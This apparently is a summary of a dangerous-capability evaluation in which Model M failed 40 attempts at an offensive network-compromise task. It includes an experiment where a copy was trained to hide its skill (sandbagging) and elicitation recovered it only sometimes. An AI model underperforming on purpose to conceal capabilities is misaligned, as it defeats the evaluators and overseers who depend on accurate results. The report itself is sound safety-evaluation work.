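> Model M did not complete the Harbour network in any of 40 attempts, so its true success rate with these settings is probably below 7 percent (95 percent confidence). The team tested the version of 20 October 2026 from 3 to 9 November 2026, with safety refusals disabled and no fine-tuning. The model ran as a single agent with a command line, a web browser and standard security tools, but no internet access. The team tried four prompts, with ten attempts each and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The model used the whole budget in 31 attempts and stopped early in the other nine. A human expert completed the network with the same tools, and another model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts with the same settings and budget. The team also trained a copy of Model M to hide its skill on a similar but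 easier network, and the same four prompts recovered that skill in 2 of 10 attempts. Model M's scores were still rising when the budget ran out. The average attempt had completed 9 of 24 steps at 25 million tokens, 11 at 50 million and 13 at 100 million. Model M is unlikely to complete this network reliably with these prompts and this budget. It may be able to do so with a larger budget or better elicitation, because its scores were still rising and the prompts often failed to recover the hidden skill. The test does not support any claim about other models.
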